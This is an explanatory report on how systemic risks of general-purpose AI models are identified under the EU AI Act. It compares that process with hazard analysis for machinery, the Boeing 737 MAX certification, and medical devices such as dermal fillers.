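# Who identifies the systemic risks of general-purpose AI: developers or external assessors

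## What does it mean to identify a systemic risk, and who could do it?

Risk identification is the step in safety work where someone decides which of a product's hazards and risks to assess. It has a long legal history for power tools and medical devices, but is newer for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that market the most advanced of these models in Europe to assess and reduce the models' "systemic risks", so someone must first decide what those risks are.

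Companies can sign the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, the company that built the model lists its systemic risks and must always include four: loss of human control over a model, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that the Act leaves key decisions about what counts as systemic risk to the private companies whose products create it. He grants that this looks reasonable on the surface, because they have the technical expertise.

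### The basic terms

Under the legal definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and others can build it into many different products. The same model can draft a letter, explain a tax form and write a computer program. A bank can use it for its help desk while a school uses it in a tutoring app. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before bringing them to market.

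The developer is the company that builds the model and puts it on the market. EU law calls it the provider, a term that also covers a company that has someone else build the model and then sells it under its own name. The bank and the school in the example are downstream providers. They offer AI systems, which are finished products with a model inside, and the Act treats systems and models separately.

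The rest of the vocabulary comes from product safety. *Safety aspects* (2014) sets it out in a guide by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) for people who write standards. A cordless drill can illustrate all of the terms.

- Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment: a cut hand, or a flooded kitchen after the bit goes through a water pipe.
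- A hazard is a potential source of harm. The spinning bit is one and the battery is another.
- A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. The drill in a locked cupboard still has its hazards, but nobody is exposed to them until someone steadies a plank with a hand two centimetres from the bit.
- Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how often something goes wrong, and whether they can still get out of the way. A slip that grazes a knuckle may happen weekly, while a snapped bit that blinds someone may happen once in a great many drills, and an assessor has to weigh both numbers in each case.
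- The intended purpose is the use for which the maker says the product is meant, here drilling holes in wood and brick. Under the AI Act advertising counts too, so a picture on the box can widen the purpose.
- Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose which the maker could expect from ordinary human behaviour, such as stirring paint with the drill. The guide includes the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities.

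The AI Act adopts the definition of risk almost word for word, but its list of definitions includes neither "harm" nor "hazard". It defines "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", though only for AI systems. A general-purpose model has no fixed purpose for an assessor to start from.

### What makes a risk systemic

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects, "actual or reasonably foreseeable", on fundamental rights, public security, people's health and safety, or society as a whole. It must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". Amendments in 2026 changed other definitions, but the amended text of *Article 3*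 leaves this one and the definition of a general-purpose AI model unchanged.

The first condition, that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, decides most cases. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A chatbot that gives bad advice on descaling a kettle creates a risk, but weaker models also give bad advice, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. The risk from a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in power grid software is a better candidate for systemic risk, if only the most advanced models can do this.

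Carey calls this definition recursive because it measures the most capable models against themselves. On a strict reading, a risk may stop being systemic when the frontier advances and the ability behind it becomes common, even though the possible harm is as large as before.

A separate rule determines which models the duty covers. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). By the count Carey cites, about twenty-five models had passed that threshold in 2025. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote it for some 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They asked the Commission to make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. The amount of computation can place a model in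 the regulated class, but a company cannot tell from it which risks to look for.

A risk can meet the second condition, significant impact on the Union market, in two ways. One is through the model's reach, which an annex to the Act measures by registered business users, with 10,000 as a benchmark. The other is through harm to health, security, rights or society, and here the word "foreseeable" is important. Article 3(65) applies it to effects, whereas product-safety law applies it to misuse. The Article does not specify who must foresee these effects.

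The third condition is spread across the value chain, meaning the companies and users from the developer through downstream providers to the public. A faulty batch of drills endangers its buyers, but a fault in a general-purpose model can appear on the same day in a bank's help desk, a school's tutoring app and a hospital's note-taking software, because all three run on the same model.

The *Code of Practice* treats these three conditions as essential. It adds six contributing characteristics for companies to consider: the risk may grow with the model's capabilities, grow with its reach, develop quickly, trigger other risks, be hard to reverse, or allow a few actors to cause disproportionate damage.

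In finance, as Carey explains, systemic risk is the danger that one failure spreads through the connections between institutions until the whole system breaks down. The AI Act's definition does not require such a cascade. It also covers harm that arises from a model's interaction with society, such as the erosion of democratic processes, and the limits of such harm are much harder to define. People who start from the same definition therefore produce lists of different lengths. The Code names four risks for every signatory, while a taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues, which Carey cites, has thirteen main entries and fifty supporting factors.

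### Six jobs

Assessing a product involves at least six activities, and the drill example shows how different parties can be responsible for them.

1. Someone decides which kinds of harm count. For the drill, legislators and standards bodies did this long ago: injury, damage to property, damage to the environment. If cheap drills put the local joiner out of work, that is no harm in this sense.
2. Someone lists the hazards of this particular product. The EU's Machinery Regulation, in the text on EUR-Lex, already names several for hand-held tools, among them accidental starting, a motor that runs on after the user lets go, vibration and the emission of hazardous substances. The manufacturer has to add whatever is peculiar to its own design, such as a battery pack that overheats next to the motor.
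3. Someone writes scenarios, the chains of events that lead from a hazard to a harm. A user changes the bit with the battery still in place, the trigger catches on a sleeve, and the bit turns into the user's palm. The manufacturer's engineers are the natural authors, since they know where the trigger sits.
4. Someone tests. The instructions for a hand-held tool must state how strongly it vibrates and how uncertain the measurement is. A technical standard usually supplies the method, and the manufacturer can take the measurements itself or hire a laboratory.
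5. Someone decides what is acceptable. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society", so no instrument can supply the answer. The committee that writes the standard for drills settles much of it. For vibration, the Regulation's section on hand-held tools sets no ceiling and requires only the printed figure, which leaves part of the judgement to the buyer who will be drilling all day.
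6. Someone checks the work. A national market surveillance authority can examine drills that are already in the shops. For certain products a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for the purpose, checks before sale.

So no single party assesses the safety of this drill. The manufacturer does a large share of the work, but it did not choose the kinds of harm to consider, the law gave it part of the hazard list, and it does not make the final decision on which risks are tolerable.

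The *Code of Practice* similarly treats identifying risks, writing scenarios, evaluating the model and deciding whether the risks are acceptable as separate steps for AI models. A company can give one of these steps to outsiders and keep the others. Identifying risks is a much broader task under the AI Act than in product-safety practice, because the ISO/IEC definition of harm covers only health, property and the environment, while Article 3(65) of the Act adds fundamental rights and society as a whole.

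### Why the list comes first

The steps come in much the same order across product safety. ISO/IEC ask the assessor to identify the likely users, then the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then each hazard, and only then to estimate the risk from those hazards. The draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, also puts hazard identification before risk estimation.

Every later step depends on the list of identified risks. Suppose nobody had thought of masonry dust when the first electric drills came out. Engineers could have measured vibration precisely, tested the trigger ten thousand times and written an accurate report that never mentioned lungs. There would have been no scenario, test or limit for dust, and an inspector who compared the report with the list would have found nothing missing. The ISO/IEC guide's definition of "safe" reflects this limitation. According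 to the guide, the word means protection from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm, although the public takes it to mean protection from all hazards.

A mistake in the list is not always permanent, because accidents and user complaints lead to additions in the next version. The *Code of Practice* requires companies to monitor their models after release and take incidents into account when they next identify risks. It also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for behaviour that nobody predicted. But the Code places that testing under the analysis of each risk already identified, so a tester exploring cyber offence may find a surprising cyber attack and still never look at, say, the model's effect on public mental health. Correction after release also means that some harm may happen first. A faulty drill may injure some users before it is recalled. Waiting for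 the first accident is much worse when a risk is systemic in the Act's sense, because the harm spreads at scale and may be impossible to reverse.

### Who could draw up the list

Legislators can list hazards in the law, as the Machinery Regulation does with accidental starting. Such a list binds every manufacturer equally, and no company can shorten it. But it reflects only what was known when parliament voted. Carey recalls EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which were based on the view that sparing small fish would protect stocks. Scientists later doubted this, because taking the large fish left a poorer breeding stock.

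A regulator applies the law and can revise its guidance faster than a legislator can amend a statute. The regulator for general-purpose models is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It could publish a list of systemic risks for all models or add a hazard for one of them, if it has people who follow the technology closely enough. In July 2025 the chairs of the Code's safety chapter doubted that it had such people. They praised the staff but wrote that nobody there had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

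The developer is the third candidate. It has seen the training data, the early versions and the failed experiments. It can start listing hazards before anyone outside knows the model exists, but it also has a financial interest in selling the product.

An outside assessor, finally, could draw up the list or add to the developer's. The general term, external assessor, covers anyone outside the developer who examines its product or its risk work. A regulator is one whenever it examines a model, though its legal powers set it apart from the rest. The others differ in what they look at and in who let them in:

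- Notified bodies test, inspect and certify. Under the AI Act they belong to the regime for high-risk AI systems, such as AI in certain medical devices, and have no corresponding role for general-purpose models.
- Contracted evaluators test a model by agreement with the developer, often before release, and depend on it for access.
- Auditors examine the developer's procedures and records, and may never touch the model.
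- Independent researchers choose their own questions, and usually work with whatever access the public or a special programme offers.

Several parties may write a list of risks together. ISO and IEC committees bring together national standards bodies, governmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. Independent experts drafted the Code, including its four mandatory risks, and companies and civil society commented on the drafts. According to ISO/IEC, the critical issue in drafting a standard is whether the committee assesses the risk, as it does for specific and known hazards, or the manufacturer does, for hazards it identifies itself.

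An independent assessor does not necessarily have a say in identifying the risks. The *Code of Practice* counts an evaluator as "independent external" if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. An evaluator can meet this definition while testing only for risks that the developer chose.

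## How do product-safety laws divide hazard analysis between manufacturers and reviewers?

Reviewers of ordinary products usually work from a list of hazards that someone else wrote. Under EU product-safety law, the manufacturer analyses the hazards of its own product, and an outside reviewer, if there is one, checks that analysis. The manufacturer also builds on earlier work, because legislators and standards committees have already written down many of the hazards of familiar products.

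Machinery is a good example because most of its hazards are old and well known. The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Its rules on standards, conformity assessment and reviewing bodies follow a common template, Decision No 768/2008/EC, to keep them consistent with the laws on other products, according to a recital in the text that the European Parliament (2023) adopted. Medical devices have their own regime.

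### What the law and the standards supply

The law itself contains the essential health and safety requirements. They mostly state a result and let the manufacturer decide how to achieve it. For instance, a machine must not start unexpectedly, but the manufacturer can choose the switch. One chapter of requirements applies to all machines, and other chapters add requirements for particular hazards, such as those of lifting or underground work.

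A requirement applies to the manufacturer only if the machine presents the corresponding hazard. The Regulation therefore obliges the manufacturer to carry out a risk assessment to find out which requirements apply, so a manufacturer who overlooks a hazard can also overlook the requirement that covers it.

Harmonised standards supply the engineering detail. The European Commission asks European standardisation organisations to draft them and publishes references to those it accepts in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a machine built to the standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer may choose other solutions, but must describe them in its technical file. If the organisations refuse the Commission's request, miss the deadline or deliver a standard that does not meet the request, the Commission can issue its own technical rules, called common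 specifications.

*Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2010), the current edition of ISO 12100, is the most general machinery standard. It gives designers a method for identifying hazards, estimating and evaluating the risks, and then removing or reducing them. More specific standards build on it, some covering one aspect of safety across many machines, such as guards, and others covering a single kind of machine. ISO 12100 does not cover risks to domestic animals, property or the environment (ISO, 2010), all of which the Regulation covers where appropriate, so a manufacturer who follows the standard fully may still have hazards left to find.

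### One saw, from its limits to its guard

Suppose a small firm builds a table saw for joinery workshops. A circular blade sticks up through a fixed bed, and the joiner pushes boards past it by hand. The saw is hypothetical, but the Regulation prescribes the steps of the hazard analysis.

The firm begins with the machine's limits, meaning what the saw is for and how, where and for how long people will use it. ISO's draft revision of ISO 12100 sorts them into use, space, time and other limits. The intended use here is cutting boards lengthwise and across. Reasonably foreseeable misuse includes working with the guard off, or sawing round logs for firewood, which can roll under the blade. The saw needs clear floor in front and behind for a four-metre board, and its blade goes blunt after a certain number of hours. The firm supplies all of this information. The Regulation defines intended use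 by the instructions, which the firm writes, so the firm could be tempted to draw the limits narrowly. But it also has to consider foreseeable misuse, so it cannot leave sawing firewood out of the analysis.

Next come the hazards, and several parties supply them. The law contributes a good number:

- A machine may restart after a stoppage only if someone deliberately restarts it, unless an automatic restart is safe. The firm must therefore check what the blade does when the electricity comes back after a power cut.
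- The machine must not eject moving parts or the piece it is working on. On a table saw the blade can catch a board and throw it back at the joiner.
- Substances that the machine creates in use must not endanger health, which brings in wood dust.
- Built-in lighting must not cause dangerous stroboscopic effects, because a blade that spins under a flickering lamp can appear to stand still.

A standard for table saws can turn the general rule on ejection into a specific device with dimensions and a test. The firm then has to add any hazards specific to its own design. If the saw connects to a phone app that sets the blade's height, for example, someone across the workshop could raise the blade while the joiner's hand is on the bed. The law has a general rule that connecting a remote device must not lead to a hazardous situation, but only someone who knows that the app moves the blade would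 see that the rule applies.

The firm estimates each risk from the severity and probability of the injury. The Regulation prescribes no formula. For the app, the injury is the permanent loss of fingers. Its probability depends on how often a hand is near the blade (dozens of times a day), how often somebody uses the app at that moment (rarely) and how often the joiner could pull away in time (hardly ever). The firm then evaluates the risk, which means deciding whether it has to reduce it, as it obviously does here.

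The law also fixes the order in which the firm must look for remedies. The firm must eliminate the hazard by design if it can, then add protective measures against what is left, and only then warn the user. A software change can stop the app from moving the blade unless the joiner presses a button on the saw, so a warning in the manual would not be enough. The saw cannot cut without a blade, so the firm adds a guard and uses the instructions to warn the joiner about the remaining risk. The guard may create a new hazard, such as a thin offcut jamming between it and the blade, so the firm has to repeat the steps.

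The firm records all this in a technical file, which lists the applicable requirements, the protective measures, the remaining risks and the test results. It keeps the file for at least ten years in case the authorities ask for it. The firm also signs a declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the saw's compliance, and puts the CE marking on the machine.

The general standard offers least help with hazards like the app. Intertek's *Bringing Safety Thinking into the Digital Age* (2025), a commentary from a testing company, says the 2010 edition never had to deal with AI, cybersecurity or remote software. Replacing it has been slow. IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), by a consultancy, reports that two drafts met negative votes. One open dispute concerned protection from moving transmission parts, a long-known hazard. The European standards bodies had until 20 January 2026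 to adopt the standard for the new Regulation, and IBF Solutions explains that by then they could adopt at most the old edition. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), an entry in the German standards institute's catalogue, lists a further draft that was open for public comment until 14 September 2026.

### When a reviewer comes in, and what it can do

The saw's category determines whether anyone outside the company examines it before sale. Annex I of the Regulation has two lists, Part A and Part B.

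| Category | Examples | Who examines the machine before sale |
|---|---|---|
| In neither list | Cordless drill | The manufacturer |
| Part B | Table saw, portable chainsaw, hand-loaded metal press | The manufacturer, if it follows standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Part A | Vehicle servicing lift, safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning | A notified body, in every case |

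A firm that builds a table saw to the full set of standards can put it on sale before any outsider has read the firm's hazard analysis. The same is true of every machine on neither list.

The Commission can move categories between the lists. It weighs how severe and reversible the injuries are, how many people they could affect and how often people are exposed, and it looks at accident data for at least the past four years. A category with a serious inherent risk goes into Part A if it also meets one of four conditions: no standards exist for it, similar serious accidents keep happening, manufacturers keep misapplying the standards, or risk-assessment methods are uncertain because the technology is new. Outside review is therefore compulsory where the written lists of hazards are least reliable. Machine-learning safety components are in Part A. A manufacturer who builds self-evolving behaviour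 into a machine must also analyse the hazards they can foresee from that behaviour's intended evolution.

The usual form of review is the type examination, in which a notified body reads the technical file and examines a specimen of the machine. It checks whether the manufacturer has applied the standards correctly and, where the manufacturer has departed from them, whether its solutions meet the requirements. If the table saw's file never mentions the app, the examiner might still see an aerial on the specimen, ask what it is for, and notice that the firm's list of requirements omits the rule on remote devices. If the saw does not meet that rule, the notified body must require the firm to correct the fault, refuse the certificate until it does, and give detailed reasons. It must also tell the other notified bodies about the refusal, which makes it harder for the firm to get a certificate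 from one of them.

A manufacturer can instead ask a notified body to approve its whole quality system. The auditors must review the technical file of at least one model in each category to verify "the manufacturer's ability to identify" the requirements that apply. This review is about the closest the Regulation comes to an outside check on how manufacturers identify risks.

However, the notified body may not fill the gap in the list. The Regulation bars the body and its assessors from helping to design the machines they assess, and from any other work that could compromise their judgement, particularly consultancy. Hazard analysis is part of design in this scheme because the manufacturer changes the saw in response to the analysis. An examiner who had written the analysis would also be reviewing their own work, and would be reluctant to find it incomplete. If a hazard were missing, the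 manufacturer could blame the examiner, even though the manufacturer alone signs the declaration.

The drawback of this separation is that the examiner starts from the manufacturer's documents. The examiner can easily see an aerial but may miss a fault deep in the software, which may appear neither in the file nor on the specimen. The scheme relies on market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products already on sale, to catch such faults. If they have reason to believe that a machine presents a risk, they evaluate it and can have it corrected, withdrawn or recalled, even if it complies with every essential requirement. When they restrict a machine that does not comply, they must also report whether the fault lies in the machine or in the standard, so that a faulty standard can be improved.

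### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities also leave the hazard analysis to the manufacturer, and many let the manufacturer's staff do some of the reviewing. In the United States, this arrangement failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total (*Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, Roll Call, 2019).

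Both aircraft had a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The engines of the MAX differ in size and position from those of earlier 737s, and Boeing added MCAS so that the aircraft would still handle like its predecessors, according to the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). MCAS counters a tendency of the nose to rise by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

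After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the plane's flight control system. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), is based on about five months of work, including two weeks with Boeing's certification documents, and on preliminary accident reports. Its findings on the certification process are better supported than those on the exact causes of the crashes.

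Boeing first designed MCAS to act in tightening turns at high speed, and later modified it to act at low speeds when the nose was pointing high into the airflow. The team's chair, Christopher Hart, wrote that it had evolved from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". But Boeing did not consistently update the system's safety assessment or its functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list how a function can fail and how bad each failure would be. Parts of the hazard analysis therefore described an earlier, milder MCAS.

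The analysis also relied on assumptions about pilots. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three more to react. The guidance tells test pilots how long to wait before they correct a fault that they know is coming, but manufacturers seem to have used it as a prediction of what airline pilots would do. For MCAS the calculation was short. The function moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, and

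0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds = 1.08 degrees,

which a pilot should be able to overcome. If the pilot needs twenty seconds, the same rate gives 5.4 degrees, provided that MCAS goes on moving the stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four seconds. It did find several that pointed the other way, among them a NASA study in which active airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Boeing also assumed that pilots who felt heavy forces on the controls would immediately re-trim the aircraft. The crews of the two flights did not act as it had assumed.

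Such assumptions affect how serious each hazard on a list appears. Engineers who assume that a pilot will correct a false activation in four seconds will see it as a nuisance and have little reason to ask what happens if the pilot does not correct it. Boeing did not identify MCAS as a function that had to meet the FAA's rule on equipment for use by the flight crew, so nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with it.

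Another missed hazard involved two systems together. Both accidents appear to have involved an interaction between MCAS and the sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Under the FAA's rule for modified aircraft, the company has to analyse whatever it changes and whatever the change affects. The sensors were in neither group, because the MAX inherited them unchanged from the previous model and MCAS depended on them without affecting them. In its later summary of its own review, the FAA (2022) listed reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second. The four-second calculation does not account for repeated commands.

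### What the regulator did not know

US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified private persons. A unit of Boeing employees made findings of compliance on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA delegated a high percentage of the approvals for the 737 MAX to them. The FAA office that supervised the unit was short of specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also heard of signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees in the unit.

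The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but information about it reached separate groups in fragments, which made it hard for anyone at the agency to see what the whole system did. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft flight crew manual during certification, so the FAA board that judged pilots' training needs was not fully aware of the function. The review team concluded that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and could not independently assess Boeing's proposed certification work for it.

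The team believed that a better-informed reviewer would have found the hazard. MCAS used the stabiliser in a way that the regulations had never accounted for. If the FAA's technical staff had known the details, the team wrote, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on this new use, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface with which the pilot raises or lowers the nose. The team made this judgement after the event, when everyone knew where to look, so it carries somewhat less weight. Still, it suggests that the FAA missed the hazard more because it lacked information than because it was unable to recognise the danger.

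The team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules then in force when they decided which regulations the MAX had to meet. Hart wrote in his covering letter that as systems become more complex, regulations are less likely to address every conceivable scenario, so a product can comply with all of them and still be unsafe. The case is not a direct test of the European scheme for machines, because a notified body is not allowed to belong to the company whose product it assesses. But notified bodies also start from the manufacturer's file, and a file that describes an earlier version of the product could mislead them in the same way.

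Two crashes are not enough reason to stop manufacturers from analysing their own aircraft. Hart noted that the same certification process had helped to produce a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved, and it did not ask the FAA to write the hazard analysis itself. It recommended that the FAA join projects early enough to know every design assumption and every later change. It also wanted manufacturers to justify the pilot reaction times they assume, and to have safety assessed by staff who are independent of the design organisation and have the authority to influence the design.

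## How do medical-device regimes divide it?

Makers of medical devices also write their own hazard analyses, but outsiders have more ways to add to them than they do with machinery. A reviewer can order extra tests, and the European Commission has written part of the hazard list for a few groups of products. Unlike machinery, a medical device may carry a serious risk if it does the patient enough good, so the analysis has to weigh harm against benefit.

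The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, requires manufacturers to "identify and analyse the known and foreseeable hazards" of each device and to keep updating the analysis throughout the device's life.

The same dermal filler, a gel injected under the skin to add volume, can fall under two sets of rules depending on its purpose. *Navigating MDR Annex XVI for Non-Medical Products* (Trilokekar and Sutch, 2024), a presentation for the notified body BSI, gives its medical use as treating facial fat loss in HIV patients on antiretroviral drugs. Clinics also use fillers to smooth wrinkles in healthy people, which is not a medical purpose. This difference affects who identifies the hazards.

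### ISO 14971, step by step

Medical-device manufacturers usually follow ISO 14971, a standard that ISO (2019) developed specifically for them. It covers implants, laboratory tests and software sold as a medical device. As with machinery, using such standards is voluntary in the EU. Suppose a small firm follows the standard for a new filler meant for HIV patients.

The firm first writes down the filler's intended use, including what it treats, in which patients and part of the body, who injects it, where, and how it works. For example, the filler might be a gel that a dermatologist injects in a clinic to treat fat loss in the cheeks of adults with HIV by filling the space under the skin. This statement affects every later step. If it mentions only cheeks, the firm has less reason to study foreseeable misuse, such as injecting the gel beside the nose.

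The manufacturer even determines whether its product is a medical device, because ISO defines one by the medical purpose the manufacturer intends. A language model sold for general use may therefore fall outside the definition, even if people ask it about their chest pains.

Like the maker of the saw, the firm must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under ISO 14971, this includes misuse by professionals as well as lay users, and deliberate misuse as well as mistakes. For example, a dermatologist might inject the gel beside the nose at a patient's request, or keep half a syringe for the next appointment.

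**Safety characteristics.** Next the firm lists the properties of the filler that could affect safety, such as how thick the gel is, how hard the doctor must press the plunger, how long the body takes to absorb the gel, and whether the raw material comes from animals or bacterial fermentation. An engineer can then look for hazards by asking what would happen if each value were too high, too low or different from one syringe to the next.

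**Hazards and hazardous situations.** The European Commission aligned its rules for products without a medical purpose with ISO 14971 (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2346*, 2022). Under these rules, the manufacturer lists the known and foreseeable hazards in both normal and fault conditions. For each hazard, it then lists the hazardous situations that foreseeable events could cause.

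One hazard of the filler is the gel itself. A hazardous situation arises when the doctor presses the plunger after the needle tip has slipped into an artery, because the gel can then block the blood supply to the eye. This belongs under normal conditions because nothing has broken, whereas a cracked seal that lets bacteria into the syringe belongs under fault conditions.

**Estimation.** The firm estimates how severe each harm would be and how probable it is. The following figures are invented, but they show the calculation. If gel enters an artery in 1 of every 10,000 injections, and 1 in 50 of the patients affected goes blind, the probability of blindness per injection is

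1/10,000 × 1/50 = 1/500,000.

If doctors give 250,000 injections a year, the firm should expect one patient to go blind about every two years. The firm has to decide about all the injections together, even though a single one looks very safe.

Some risks do not allow such a calculation. The companion guidance from ISO (2020) has separate sections on random faults, systematic faults and risks whose probability nobody can estimate. A seal that occasionally cracks has a random fault, and an engineer can test a thousand seals and count the failures. A programming error is a systematic fault, which produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Nobody can count how often an undiscovered error will cause harm.

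The firm then **evaluates** each risk by comparing the estimate with criteria for acceptable risk. ISO requires the firm to set objective criteria but lets it choose the acceptable levels. The EU's Medical Device Regulation limits that choice by requiring that risks be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, and compatible with a high level of protection given the current state of the art.

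To control the risks, the firm has to look for remedies in much the same order as the maker of a table saw, beginning with the design. It could choose a gel that a doctor can dissolve with an enzyme if it ends up in the wrong place, and supply a blunt tube instead of a sharp needle. The instructions can then warn about any remaining danger. The firm must also analyse any new risk a remedy brings, such as an allergy to the enzyme.

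After these steps, the firm judges each residual risk separately and then judges the total, for which it may use different criteria. A filler with twenty individually acceptable risks could still be too dangerous to sell. The firm must also tell users about the remaining risks. The standard does not cover the decision to treat a particular patient, because only the patient or a doctor who knows the patient's health can make some of these decisions.

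**Production and post-production information.** Before sale, the firm checks whether it has carried out its plan. After sale, it collects information from its factory, from users and from public sources about similar products. Trevino's description of this stage of the standard includes a check for hazards and hazardous situations that nobody had identified before. If a dermatologist reports a reaction the firm never considered, the firm has to assess the new risk and decide whether to do anything about the syringes already in clinics.

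The manufacturer is responsible for all these steps. Doctors, patients and researchers may supply the evidence, but the manufacturer decides how to use it in the analysis.

### What a notified body looks for in the risk file

According to the Council of the European Union, EU law sorts medical devices into four classes by intended purpose and inherent risks, and the class determines whether a notified body must be involved before sale. Absorbable fillers are in class III, the highest, and permanent ones are in class IIb, according to Trilokekar and Sutch. For many devices in the middle classes, IIa and IIb, the notified body may read a representative sample of the files. Its sampling plan must cover every device on the certificate before the certificate expires, after at most five years.

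The notified bodies have agreed on what they want to see in manufacturers' technical documentation. *Best Practice Guidance for the Submission of Technical Documentation* (2026), published by their European association, Team-NB, combines more than twenty guides by individual members. It explains that test reports alone are not enough to show that a device meets the requirements. Manufacturers should link each test to the numbered risks in their risk assessment, so that a reviewer can see which risks each document addresses.

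Suppose risk 17 in the filler's file is an injection into an artery, and the firm says it has reduced this risk by making the plunger easier to press slowly. The reviewer looks for the test behind that claim and can ask for one if no test report refers to risk 17. This check can reveal a listed risk that the firm has not dealt with properly, but not a risk that the firm never listed.

To find a missing risk, the reviewer needs information that does not come from the list. The European Parliament and Council require notified bodies to examine several other parts of the manufacturer's work:

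- The scientific literature search. If published case reports describe patients who had strokes after filler injections, and the risk file never mentions strokes, the reviewer can see the gap.
- Laboratory tests, simulated use and computer models, together with the conclusions that the manufacturer drew from them.
- The clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's assessment of evidence from patients. The notified body must make sure that it fits the risk analysis.
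- The connection between all this evidence and the manufacturer's risk management.

The notified body must also consider relevant standards, official guidance and common specifications, even when the manufacturer does not claim to follow them. A manufacturer therefore cannot keep a well-known hazard out of the review by ignoring the document that describes it.

As with machinery, the reviewer still starts mostly from the manufacturer's own material, and may miss the same articles that the firm's literature search missed. That material is also sometimes incomplete, which Team-NB lists among the most common causes of delay, and some files state the intended purpose differently in different places. A reviewer who does not know whether a filler is for cheeks or for the whole face cannot judge whether its list of hazards is complete.

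If the evidence is insufficient, the notified body must either test the device itself or have the manufacturer do it. The notified body has even more influence in a type examination, where it draws up a test plan that identifies "all relevant and critical parameters" and must document why it chose them. If it suspects that the gel breaks into small particles, it can put particle size in the plan, even if the manufacturer gave it little attention. It may accept the manufacturer's test reports only if they come from a competent conformity assessment body that is independent of the manufacturer.

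This is still different from writing the hazard analysis for the firm. Under European Commission guidance, notified-body staff may not assess a device if they were directly involved in its design or manufacture, and they must generally wait three years before assessing a former employer's products. They may exchange technical information with manufacturers and explain the rules to them, which would allow a reviewer to ask about a missing hazard.

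The notified body continues to oversee the manufacturer after certifying a device. Their contract must require the manufacturer to send it vigilance reports, which describe incidents with devices in use, and the body also carries out unannounced audits. Before certification, it decides whether the manufacturer's plan for monitoring the device after sale is adequate, given the clinical evidence and the risk analysis, so it can influence how the manufacturer will look for hazards that no one has yet identified.

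### Where the Commission names the risks

The Medical Device Regulation also covers six groups of products that have no medical purpose. They include coloured contact lenses, cosmetic implants, wrinkle fillers, equipment for removing fat, lasers for removing hair or tattoos, and devices that stimulate the brain with electric currents or magnetic fields. The European Commission explains that these products resemble medical devices in how they work and in their risks.

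The Commission does part of the risk identification for these products. Its 2022 implementing regulation sets out a general method based on ISO 14971, and its annexes list specific risks for each product group. In the recitals, the Commission reasoned that manufacturers needed a common method because the products are so varied, and that proper risk management made it "necessary to identify specific risk factors" for each group.

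Another reason may be that these products offer no medical benefit to offset their risks. A patient with severe fat loss may reasonably accept a risk that would be hard to justify for someone who wants fewer wrinkles. The law therefore requires a product without a medical purpose to present no risk, or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection.

The lists cover much more than a product's materials and mechanics. For coloured contact lenses, the European Commission tells manufacturers to consider that customers may buy them without an optician's fitting, from a shop whose staff know little about eyes. It also tells them to consider wearers who do not wash their hands, who keep the lenses in the original packaging between uses, or who drive or swim with them in. An engineer who studied only the lens could easily miss these hazards, because they depend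 on how lenses are sold and worn.

The Commission names 29 hazards and harms for cosmetic implants, from visible wrinkling to a cancer associated with breast implants. One is that an implant may limit the diagnosis of other cancers, so it could harm a woman even if it works as its maker intended. The list for fillers has 23 entries, including infection, nerve injury, severe allergic reactions and blindness.

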